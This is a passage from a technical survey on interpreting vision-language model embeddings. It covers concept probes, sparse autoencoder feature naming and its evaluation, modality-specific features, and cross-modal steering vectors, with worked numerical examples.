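| Random phrases | 0.482 | 0.300 | 0.508 | 0.338 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 | 0.498 | 0.338 |
| TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 | 0.549 | 0.288 |

Text-To-Concept did no better than phrases picked at random from the candidates. That supports the criticism more strongly than it supports the fix, whose advantage on the ordinary ResNet-50 is small. The random phrases are a fairly demanding baseline because the candidates were all written for classes that the model had predicted. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between phrases that refer to the same region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern". TEXTER also applies the map, which was trained on photographs, to artificial images, where its error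 could be larger.

The criticism applies mainly to using an image's concept scores as reasons for the model's prediction. *TextCAVs* multiplies each direction by the gradient of a class output, and CounTEX looks for changes that alter the prediction, so both take the final layer into account. In CounTEX's best example, a classifier mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and the weights indicated adding "water" and removing "field". When Kim, Oh and colleagues edited the photo to put water in the background, the classifier gave the right answer. But this classifier ran on CLIP embeddings, so the example doesn't test the maps.

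Canizales and colleagues test which concepts a classifier's prediction depends on by mapping its embedding into CLIP's space, erasing some concepts, mapping the result back and checking whether the prediction changes. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For some photos of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the prediction, which suggests the classifier was relying on the surroundings.

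This tests influence directly, but the explanations are far from unique, since a single image often has hundreds of such sets. The search also assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. This held in 53 to 99% of checks, depending on the classifier and the type of images. The processing can also change a prediction when no concept has been erased. This happened often in VGG19 classifiers with one erasure method, so Canizales and colleagues dropped that method for those classifiers and excluded images with this problem from the other tests.

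### How much language the encoder needs

The 85% accuracy of the self-supervised transformers shows that an encoder can learn broad categories without words. Language still enters through the map, which learns from CLIP's embeddings of many photos, so the result is similar to a linear probe's. The categories can be read from the embeddings, but the encoder may not organise images the way words do.

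Moayeri and colleagues also turned vectors into words. They took the weight vector for each ImageNet class from three classifiers, mapped it into CLIP's space, and used it to guide the language model GPT-2 in completing "Image of a" with one word. People judged the word relevant to the class for 94% of vectors from a Swin transformer, 95% from a ResNet-50 and 92% from a self-supervised DINO transformer. These similar rates suggest that the encoder's training mattered little here, although the DINO model's class vectors came from labelled data and the method again relied on CLIP for the translation.

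In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues ran a more direct test, without using CLIP to translate. They trained a linear map from an image encoder's output to the input of a frozen language model, which then described the image. They compared BEIT, trained on images alone, a network trained on category labels, and CLIP's image encoder, trained on captions. All three conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, about equally well. The encoders trained with labels or captions better conveyed which animal it was, such as a hippo or an elephant.

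Language supervision therefore seems to matter more for fine categories than for general visual properties. This is compatible with the 85% result because 17 broad categories are much easier to separate than similar species, and because self-supervised methods differ in how clearly they separate objects. In a model trained without language, a text-derived probe is more likely to fail for the name of a species than for a word describing its size, and a good result with DINO doesn't guarantee one with BEIT.

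## Naming learned features with words

A probe that starts from a word can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Researchers can instead search a model's embeddings for recurring features and name them afterwards. This can reveal concepts nobody expected, but each name is a claim that a word matches a direction, and that claim can be wrong in the same ways as a text-derived probe.

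### Writing an embedding as a sum of words

SpLiCE, a method from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, still starts from words but considers them all together. It writes an image embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings with positive weights. The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, without near-duplicates. Let z be the image embedding and let the columns of C be the word embeddings, all centred and rescaled to length one. The weights w are the solution of

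$$\min_{w\ge 0}\;\lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the sum of words is from the image embedding. The second adds up the weights, so a larger λ leaves fewer words in the sum. Bhalla and colleagues chose values of λ that left 5 to 20 words per image.

Suppose that an image has the embedding (0.80, 0.56, 0.20, 0) and that λ is 0.25:

| Word | Word embedding | Cosine with the image | SpLiCE weight |
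|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| "fruit" | (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| "red" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| "table" | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

Ordinary concept scores would rank "fruit" above "red", but SpLiCE gives "fruit" no weight because "apple" already accounts for most of the match between "fruit" and the image. "Table" also gets no weight, because its cosine is below λ. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show that a concept is missing from the image.

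The weights have to be positive because most concepts have no opposite. It isn't clear what "minus tiger" would mean, and even antonyms such as "day" and "night" don't have opposite embeddings in CLIP. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the sums came slightly closer to the image embeddings but matched human captions less well.

SpLiCE also assumes that an image's embedding is roughly the sum of its concepts. To check this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas and approximated the canvas's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best fit used nearly equal weights, 0.48 and 0.45, but its cosine similarity to the canvas's embedding was only 0.76.

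In tests on an open version of CLIP, the sums of words did nearly as well as the original embeddings at zero-shot classification. Yet their cosine similarity to the originals was often no higher than that of sums built from a dictionary of 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the words capture an image's meaning and leave out non-semantic detail. Zero-shot accuracy can't establish this, because it only measures information that can be recovered by comparison with text embeddings. A visual concept with no word in the vocabulary could be lost without affecting accuracy, unless a class name depended on it. This happened on ImageNet, where accuracy rose considerably once the vocabulary included class names such as "red-breasted merganser".

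The words SpLiCE selects are often informative. For ImageNet's monarch butterfly class, they included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation photos in that class show purple flowers. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero on photos of faces lowered zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

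### Learning the features before naming them

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts SpLiCE's fixed dictionary with methods that learn the dictionary from data. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. A sparse one can use more numbers than the input has, but only a few can be nonzero at once. *Position* (2025) argues that this design makes sparse autoencoders especially suitable for discovering unknown concepts.

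For an embedding x, a sparse autoencoder computes

$$f=\text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the activations:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Many versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. SpLiCE solves only for the weights, but a sparse autoencoder also learns the directions, so it needs no words or labels.

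In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and named its features with CLIP's text encoder. They embedded the 20,000 most frequent English words and gave each feature the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the feature's direction. In effect, each name is the word that best describes an image containing only that feature. The names included "striped", "turquoise" and "asleep", and the images that most activated "asleep" showed sleeping animals of several species.

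Those examples came from the features that were most similar to their names. For a fairer test, Rao and colleagues showed people the top images for features with high, intermediate and low similarity. As similarity fell, the images became less consistent and the names less accurate, and some features in the lowest group had no recognisable meaning. Overall, though, people rated the features as more consistent and better named than CLIP's individual neurons.

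They also ran a small test on scene photos with labelled attributes, using the attribute names as the vocabulary. They divided the number of matches that were both predicted and true by the number that were either. The named features scored 18.3%, while searching directly with the attribute names scored 22.0%. Starting from the words may therefore work better when the analyst already knows which concepts to look for.

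Another test used photos of land birds and water birds. The background always matched the kind of bird in the training photos, but often didn't in the test photos. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier that used five features per class. Keeping only its bird-related features raised accuracy from 82.8 to 89.4%, while removing those features instead lowered it to 60.8%. The names were therefore good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, which is much easier than separating "striped" from "spotted".

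Few features can be named under stricter checks. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found 140 valid concepts, such as "smile", in an autoencoder with thousands of features. Many of the other features could still be meaningful, since the vocabulary covered only simple concepts.

An autoencoder trained again from a different random start may also find different features. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five autoencoders, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings. After they paired the features as well as possible across runs, the average similarity was 0.16 for all features and 0.92 for the 512 most active, which accounted for about 99% of total activation. The remaining features include clear but rare concepts, such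 as "yaks", so a rare concept's absence from one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Features that respond to one modality

Contrastive training puts images and texts in one space, so we might expect a single "surfboard" feature that responds to photos and captions alike. To find out whether such features exist, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions. They computed a modality score for each feature i:

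$$\text{ModalityScore}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_i]}$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.09 on images and 0.01 on texts has a score of 0.9. A score of 1 means the feature responds only to images, and a score of 0 means it responds only to texts.

In all four models tested (CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2), most features scored near 0 or 1. When Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted the features by activation, almost all the weight was at these two extremes.

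The directions of these features separate images from text less sharply than their activations do. Papadimitriou and colleagues used each direction to classify embeddings as image or text, and many did little better than chance. They attribute the difference to the rule that keeps only the strongest activations. Suppose a feature has to reach 0.25 to stay on, and it reaches 0.30 on photos of dogs and 0.20 on captions about dogs. The feature will then respond only to the photos, although the two values differ by just 0.10.

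The word "dog" may be the nearest text to an image-only feature, but an analyst can't check that name by encoding the word and passing it through the autoencoder, because the word won't activate the feature.

Features from the two modalities can still work in pairs. For an image feature i and a text feature j, with directions d<sub>i</sub> and d<sub>j</sub>, the bridge score is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[f_i^{\text{image}}f_j^{\text{text}}\right]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

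where the average is over matching images and captions. Suppose that an image feature for surfboards has an activation of 0.6 on a tenth of the pairs, and a text feature for surfing has an activation of 0.5 on the same pairs. The average product is 0.03, and with a cosine of 0.4 between the directions, the bridge score is 0.012. If an unrelated text feature is on equally often but independently, the average product is 0.003. With a cosine of 0.1, its bridge score is only 0.0003.

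The cosine is essential because a text feature with an activation of 0.5 on every caption would have the same average product of 0.03 with the surfboard feature, yet provide no information about surfboards. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that strong pairs usually form groups. For example, the image feature for surfboards connects to several text features for related descriptions, so a single word may be a poor summary of it.

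### Finding the shared features

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), argues that the division partly results from how people train the autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder only has to reconstruct its input, and many different sets of features can do this equally well. Dhimoïla and colleagues choose among them by assuming that a truly shared concept has the same energy, or average squared activation, in both modalities:

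$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_k^2]$$

Equal energy in images and captions is not enough to show that a feature represents the same concept in both. A feature could respond to dogs in photos and to plural nouns in captions, and still have equal energy by coincidence. The training method therefore also adds a small reward for giving an image and its own caption similar activations across all features.

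The method was tested on artificial data with known features. When the shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the reward raised the autoencoder's accuracy in recovering each feature's pattern of use from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, accuracy was about 0.82 with or without the reward, so the reward didn't seem to create false shared features.

They then trained ordinary and aligned autoencoders on a million embeddings from each of six models. The first two columns of results give the ratio of image-text alignment explained by shared features to alignment explained by single-modality features. The last two give the loss in retrieval recall after removing the single-modality features.

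| Model | Ratio, ordinary | Ratio, aligned | Recall lost, ordinary | Recall lost, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The ratio rose more than tenfold only in CLIP ViT-B/32, although Dhimoïla and colleagues describe an increase of that size across models. In the other models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. They also conclude that shared features account for all the alignment between images and texts. The results for SigLIP 2 and OpenCLIP-L fit this conclusion well, but CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 0.125 in recall without its single-modality features.

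Most features in the aligned autoencoders were shared between images and texts and were moderately active. A few single-modality features had very high energy and acted like a constant offset for images or for texts. Removing all the single-modality features nearly closed the modality gap while preserving retrieval and zero-shot performance. These offsets may also explain part of the earlier result, because weighting features by activation gives them a lot of influence.

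The same separation can remove text-only features from a text-derived direction. To search for a sapphire, Dhimoïla and colleagues added the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a ruby photo. The text-only features in the added embedding move the query away from the embeddings of real images. On a measure of how much such queries differ from real images, using only the shared features lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.77 in CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP 2.

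These results apply only to the autoencoders' reconstructions, which left out 12 to 26% of the variation in the embeddings. Concepts in the missing part may or may not be shared.

Another option is to build sparse features into the model during contrastive training. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) does this and finds that most features respond to similar content in images and text, so an analyst can name a feature after the words that activate it most. The match isn't always exact. One feature responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it are mostly names of cities.

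### Names written by language models

Naming a feature by its nearest text requires a text encoder that shares the feature's space. A more general method collects the images that activate the feature most and prompts a vision-language model to describe what they have in common. The description can be a phrase or a sentence and isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary.

However, the top images may have several things in common. Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts*, examined directions from an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on animal photos. They used CLIP to choose words for the top images, but the same problem arises with a language model. CLIP named one direction "underwater" when given whole images, but "blue" when given only the patches that activated it most. Another direction's name changed from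 "insects" to "verde" ("green" in Spanish and Italian). The names from patches are more plausible, because an early layer processes only small areas of an image.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes features without using example images. It gives an image encoder a blank white picture, adds a feature's direction to the encoder's activations, and has the attached language model describe the picture. Nothing else in the picture can influence the description. But a blank picture with one strong feature is unlike anything in training, so the description may not reflect what the feature does in ordinary photos.

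*LINE* (2026) also uses a language model, but in an iterative process instead of a single attempt at a name.

### How to test a name

Researchers have no standard test for whether a name fits a learned feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that different papers use different scores, often without theoretical justification, and proposes sanity checks for the scores.

One common test uses synthetic images. *CoSy* (2024) uses an image generator to draw the named concept, then compares how strongly a feature responds to these pictures and to random photos. One score, the AUC, is the chance that a synthetic picture activates the feature more than a random photo does. The other is the difference in average activation between the synthetic pictures and the random photos, divided by the standard deviation for the random photos.

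*CoSy* validated its test on 50 output neurons of image classifiers, whose correct names are their classes. The correct names consistently scored high and random names scored low. This comparison is necessary but easy to pass, since "dog" only has to score higher than something like "bridge". It doesn't show whether the test can tell "dog" from "wolf", or how well the test works on hidden features whose correct names nobody knows.

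The test can also fail to detect that a name is too narrow. Suppose a feature responds equally to all animals, a tenth of the random photos show animals, and the proposed name is "dog". Every synthetic dog image activates the feature more than the 90% of photos without animals and ties with the rest. If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.95, the same as for the correct name, "animal".

Analysts can catch a name that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a feature that activates on all animals, by testing it on new photos. A person or a language model uses only the name to predict which photos will activate the feature, and the analyst compares the predictions with the real activations. If 2% of the photos show dogs and 8% show other animals, predictions based on "dog" will include only a fifth of the photos that activate the feature. The photos need to be varied, because if all the animals in them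 are dogs, "dog" and "animal" will lead to the same predictions.

Some scores compare a name only with the other candidates. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses synthetic images, and computes the average activation a(k) for each label k. The score is then

$$\phi(k)=\frac{a(k)-\min_t a(t)}{\max_t a(t)-\min_t a(t)}$$

where t ranges over all the labels. If the activations for the candidates range from 0.1 to 0.6 and "striped" gets 0.5, its score is 0.8. But the best candidate always scores 1, even if the activations only range from 0.01 to 0.03 and the feature barely responds to any of the labels. An analyst should therefore report the raw activations too.

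All of these tests involve images. For sounds, the synthetic test would need a generator that can reliably produce the named sound. For a protein model, most people would learn little from looking at the top examples, so names would need to be checked against laboratory measurements or expert annotations of the proteins.

### When no word fits

Naming a feature by its nearest text always produces a name, even for a meaningless direction, because some word is always the nearest. If 20,000 word embeddings pointed in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, the closest would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with any given direction. Real word embeddings are not random, so finding the baseline similarity for a particular model would require running the naming method on random directions.

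A fixed similarity cut-off can't reliably determine whether a name fits a feature, because the similarities depend on preprocessing. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the highest similarities between features and words were about 0.15 to 0.2 when they subtracted the autoencoder's bias from the word embeddings. Without the subtraction, correct names had similarities above 0.42. Yet more than 95% of the best matches were the same either way.

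Rao and colleagues showed that a feature's name depends on which words are in the vocabulary. Two of their features were named "bridges", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they removed that word, the names became "prague" and "lisbon"; Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the features got those names instead. A reader who saw only "prague" would probably conclude that the model recognises a city.

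A naming method can also rank the wrong word first when the right one is among the candidates. Schmalwasser and colleagues made one direction for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, so they knew what each should represent, and ranked 20,000 words for each. Nine directions got sensible names, such as "aircraft" for aeroplanes, but the frog direction was named "mating", with "frog" in fifth place. In the same test on handwritten digits, the direction for the digit one was named "makefile". CLIP classified 96.2% of the CIFAR-10 images and 87.2% of the digits correctly, so high accuracy on a dataset doesn't guarantee a good name for every direction.

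Using each name only once creates further errors. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) matches learned directions to class names one to one. It compares each direction with the average image embedding of each class and chooses the matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose direction A has a similarity of 0.9 with "dog" and 0.8 with "cat", while direction B has 0.7 with "dog" and 0.1 with "cat". Naming A "cat" and B "dog" gives a total of 1.5, while the reverse gives 1.0, so A is named "cat" even though it is closer to "dog".

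Several words can describe a feature that has no single name. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a direction for "a red apple", which the nearest-word method would call either "red" or "apple". They analyse directions from the weights of CLIP's attention heads and write each one as a sum of a few phrases with positive weights, much like SpLiCE. For one direction, the phrases were "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". The closest phrase alone would have suggested girls, but the list shows that the direction represents pairs.

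Their method favours phrases similar to those it has already chosen. Without this preference, the sums of phrases were closer to the original directions, but the lists were harder to interpret. The preference could also hide a direction that combines two unrelated concepts. Even with 50 phrases, none of the methods they tested could reconstruct every direction. As with SpLiCE, replacing the directions with these sums hardly changed zero-shot accuracy, but that shows little about visual information that words don't capture.

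A safer approach is to leave some features unnamed. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, look for features that influence CLIP's output but don't match any label well. They average the embeddings of a feature's top images, measure the cosine similarity between that average and each label's embedding, and subtract the average's cosine similarity with an empty prompt. A negative score means that the empty prompt fits better than the label. They flag features whose best label scores low and which have a large effect on the output, or a high activation as a substitute for measuring that effect.

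One analysis of CLIP ViT-L/14 covered 17,455 features and used the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as labels. A substantial share of the features matched even their best label poorly, including features for clip art, video game graphics, US states and pairs of similar-looking objects. Most of these concepts have good names that weren't in the list of object classes, so the first response to a poor match should be to try more words.

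Other features may have no consistent meaning to name. Dreyer and colleagues found that the top images of most features were not very similar, especially for features with low activations. An analyst should therefore check that a feature's top images have something in common before naming it.

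## Steering tests of whether text and image directions are shared

Comparing a text direction with an image direction shows how similar they are, but not whether the model uses them in the same way. Both might reflect something that usually accompanies the concept, or their similarity might be low only because they differ in coordinates that don't affect the output. Steering, which adds a direction to the model's activations, is a more direct test because it measures causal effect. If adding a direction computed only from sentences about happy people makes a model draw happier faces, that direction affects how the model depicts happiness, regardless of its cosine similarity to an image-derived direction.

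### Building and adding a steering vector

*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each model uses the same weights to produce both text and images, one token at a time.

The experiment used eight concepts with opposite poles, such as sad and happy, with 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of images for each. The sentences in a pair differ only in the pole, as in "a chef is sad" and "a chef is happy". Each image pair came from one generated picture, which an image editor changed towards each pole while keeping everything else the same.

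The steering vector at layer ℓ is the average difference between the activations of the two members of a pair:

$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{+}_{i,\ell}-h^{-}_{i,\ell}\right)$$

Here h is the activation at the last token of a sentence, or the average over all the tokens of an image. Both members of a pair belong to the same modality, so the subtraction cancels any constant offset between images and text. Zeng and colleagues then rescaled the vector to length one and added it, multiplied by a strength α, to every token the model generated:

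$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha\,\hat v_\ell$$

A positive α should make the output happier and a negative α should make it sadder. The same vector can be applied to text or images without adaptation. The experiments steered four neighbouring layers at a time (eight in Emu3.5, which is deeper) in the early, middle or late part of the model.

To score the results, the researchers generated outputs from 20 neutral prompts per concept. The AI model Gemini 3.7 Flash compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without being told which was which, and chose the one that showed more of one of the concept's two poles. That pole was picked at random, so Gemini couldn't succeed just by spotting the output that looked damaged. A tie counted as a failure. On 320 pairs, Gemini's agreement with human reviewers was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

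The share of correct choices, averaged over the range of strengths, gives the area under the curve (AUC). Cross-modal recovery divides the transferred vector's AUC by the native vector's. For images, it is

$$\text{Rec}_{\text{img}}=\frac{\text{AUC}(\text{text vector on images})}{\text{AUC}(\text{image vector on images})}$$

If the text vector reaches 0.60 and the image vector 0.80, recovery is 0.75.

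### Transfer in both directions

These are the results for UniAR's middle layers, with the cosine between the text and image vectors for each concept:

| Concept | Cosine | Text vector's recovery on images | Image vector's recovery on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad, happy) | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age (young, old) | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness (clean, dirty) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos (peaceful, chaotic) | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
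| Size (small, large) | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Depth (far, near) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Position (left, right) | −0.02 | 0.07 | – |
| Colour (blue, red) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The average of 0.84 includes position, but the average of 0.74 excludes it because even the native text vector for position barely changed the text. Without position, text vectors recover 95% of the effect on images, so the two directions of transfer differ more than the averages suggest.

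Steering for position failed in most settings, including many that used native vectors, so the failure is weak evidence about whether text and images share a direction. Averaging over all the tokens may be unsuitable for position, because moving a vase from left to right puts similar content at different tokens and may hardly change the average. The failure does help check the judge, since it shows that an arbitrary change to an output doesn't get a high score.

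In the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors recovered 123% and 129% of the image vectors' effect on images. These percentages are high partly because the image vectors were weak, with an average AUC of 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. Multiplying average recovery by the image vectors' average AUC gives the text vectors an AUC of roughly 0.55 in Emu3.5 and Liquid and 0.70 in UniAR. Text vectors therefore probably steered images best in UniAR, although it had the lowest recovery.

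Transfer from images to text depended heavily on the layer. Liquid's image vectors recovered 39% of the effect on text in the middle layers and 91% in the late ones. For Emu3.5, the figures were 59% and 87%. UniAR's recovery was highest in its early layers, at 96%. Someone who tested only Liquid's middle layers could wrongly conclude that its image directions have little effect on text.

Recovery also compares vectors at different strengths. Zeng and colleagues increased the strength, α, in each setting until the outputs broke down. For images, the highest usable α was 1.5 times as large with a text vector as with an image vector in UniAR, and at least three times as large in the other two models. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the text vector can produce the same effect as the image vector before the image breaks down, but it may need a larger α to do so.

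UniAR's results may be better than those of a typical model of this kind, because Zeng and colleagues settled on it after quick tests gave encouraging results, even for concepts such as depth that had failed before. They had already tried several earlier models, but the images those models produced were too poor.

### Similar effects from nearly perpendicular vectors

Image and text steering vectors can be similar even though images and text occupy separate regions. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as it is from the average sad image. Yet the direction from sad to happy is partly similar in images and text, with a cosine of 0.47. Two random directions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

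In UniAR, concepts whose text and image vectors were more similar transferred better from text to images, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Transfer from images to text showed almost no such relation (0.17). Emu3.5 and Liquid showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.69 for transfer to text and slightly negative ones for transfer to images. Zeng and colleagues point out that in each model the relation appears where native vectors steer well, which is also where recovery is most reliable.

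Depth is the most striking exception. Its text and image vectors are almost perpendicular, yet each does nearly as well as the native vector in the other modality. A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose that only the first of three coordinates affects how near an object appears in the output, and that the two vectors are

image vector = (0.20, 0.98, 0) and text vector = (0.20, 0, 0.98).

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.04, but adding either one at a strength of 10 raises the first coordinate by 2, so both have the same effect on depth. The low cosine comes from the other coordinates, which don't affect the output.

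The same numbers show why a vector that steers a concept can be useless for detecting it. The image vector is the average difference between near and far images. When an analyst scores those images with the text vector, the average difference in score is the length of the image vector multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors. For depth in UniAR, the text vector would give only about 3% of the difference that the image vector gives, which is no more than a random direction might give. This text vector makes generated objects look nearer, but as a probe it would hardly distinguish near objects from far ones. For emotion, the text vector would give 47% of the difference. These figures follow from how the vectors are defined, not from a detection test, whose results would also depend on how widely the scores vary within each group.

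Zeng and colleagues steered text generation with averages of the text and image vectors, and no average clearly beat the text vector alone. If the two vectors were noisy estimates of one shared direction, averaging them should give a better estimate, so this result suggests that they differ by more than random error.

### Concepts that belong to one modality

Some concepts have no obvious counterpart in the other modality. Zeng and colleagues built a vector in UniAR from pairs of formal and colloquial sentences, such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go". Adding it to images produced suits, dress shoes and neatly stacked laundry, although none of the sentences were about clothes or tidiness. A vector from English and French versions of the same sentences gave houses mansard roofs, filled signs with invented French-looking words, and made people look more feminine.

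Vectors derived from images had comparable effects on text. Steering towards low resolution made descriptions shorter and vaguer, with phrases such as "I'm not sure what I'm doing". One answer fell from 65 words to 36, while other vectors of the same size, including random ones, produced answers of 57 to 73 words.

These examples show that a vector can transfer between text and images even when the concept means different things in each. Formal language and formal clothes tend to occur together, so the vector may represent that association rather than a single idea of formality. The suits would be false positives for a probe meant to detect formal language in documents.

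A vector can also affect the model without visibly changing what it writes. The vector for camera height clearly raised or lowered the viewpoint in images but hardly changed the text the model wrote freely. But when the model had to complete "The shot was taken from", the probability of "below" rose from 3.7% to 12.8% and that of "above" fell from 21.1% to 4.7%. Neither word was the most probable, so a test based only on generated text would have missed the effect.

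### Why an earlier study found transfer in one direction

Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier 2026 paper by Wang and Li, which found that text vectors transfer well to image generation but image vectors transfer poorly to text. That paper mainly studied BAGEL, a model whose layout could produce this asymmetry. According to *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026), each of BAGEL's layers has one set of weights used for generating both text and images and another used only for generating images. A direction from image generation may therefore depend on weights that text generation doesn't use.

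Separate weights can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Li also found limited transfer in models that generate text and images in one stream. They also used a different method, building their image vectors from short text inputs instead of edited pictures and testing text generation with short answers instead of free descriptions. The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions, since image vectors recovered only 39% of the effect on text in Liquid's middle layers.

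How a model represents images probably affects transfer too. UniAR's image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, so some of the correspondence between text and images may exist before the tokens reach the shared layers. Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that this is why transfer is weaker in those two models. Text vectors still steered images in both, so text-to-image transfer doesn't require language-aligned tokens.

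A model trained to generate both text and images may still keep them separate internally. *The Narrow Gate* found that image and text activations are more separated in models trained from scratch to generate both than in models adapted from language models or able to generate only text. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that facts edited on the text side mostly don't appear in generated images. A shared direction for "happy" is compatible with both findings because it requires only that one kind of change has similar effects in the image and text regions of activation space.

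### Steering how a model interprets a picture

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied six emotions in Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, which accept images but generate only text. They built text vectors from stories and image vectors from faces and scenes, then added these vectors at the image tokens while the model processed an image of a new face.

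The text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but they steered the models about equally well. In Qwen3-VL, image vectors raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by 4.96, multiplying its probability by about 140, and lowered the log-probability of the other emotions by 1.43 on average. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steering changed the predicted emotion for 47% of faces but the predicted gender for only 2%, so the effect was fairly specific to emotion.

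Xing and colleagues also tested whether the emotions have similar relations to one another in text and images. They found the rotation that best matched text vectors to image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the text vector for the sixth. The cosine between the rotated vector and the sixth emotion's image vector was 0.29 to 0.53 with three of the four image collections, and 0.08 to 0.21 with RAF-DB, a set of real faces. The match therefore depends on which images define the concept, as well as on the modality.

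In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, adding text-derived directions at the image tokens never led the model to report an absent concept. The difference may come from the task, since changing how a model interprets an existing face is probably easier than making it report an object that isn't in the picture. The studies also built their vectors differently, one by averaging over many stories and the other from a single short prompt per concept. Steering can change how Gemma-3-27B interprets faces. Xing and colleagues did this by averaging emotion vectors from the three other models and mapping the averages into Gemma-3-27B, although these averages combined text and image sources.

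Text vectors can make a model more accurate on visual tasks. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues added vectors from text-only language models to multimodal models built on those language models. A post about the work, *text steers vision*, reports gains of 15.8% on spatial reasoning and 34.2% on counting. It is less clear why the vectors help. A "counting" vector might change how the model represents the number of objects in the image, or it might just make the model answer more carefully.

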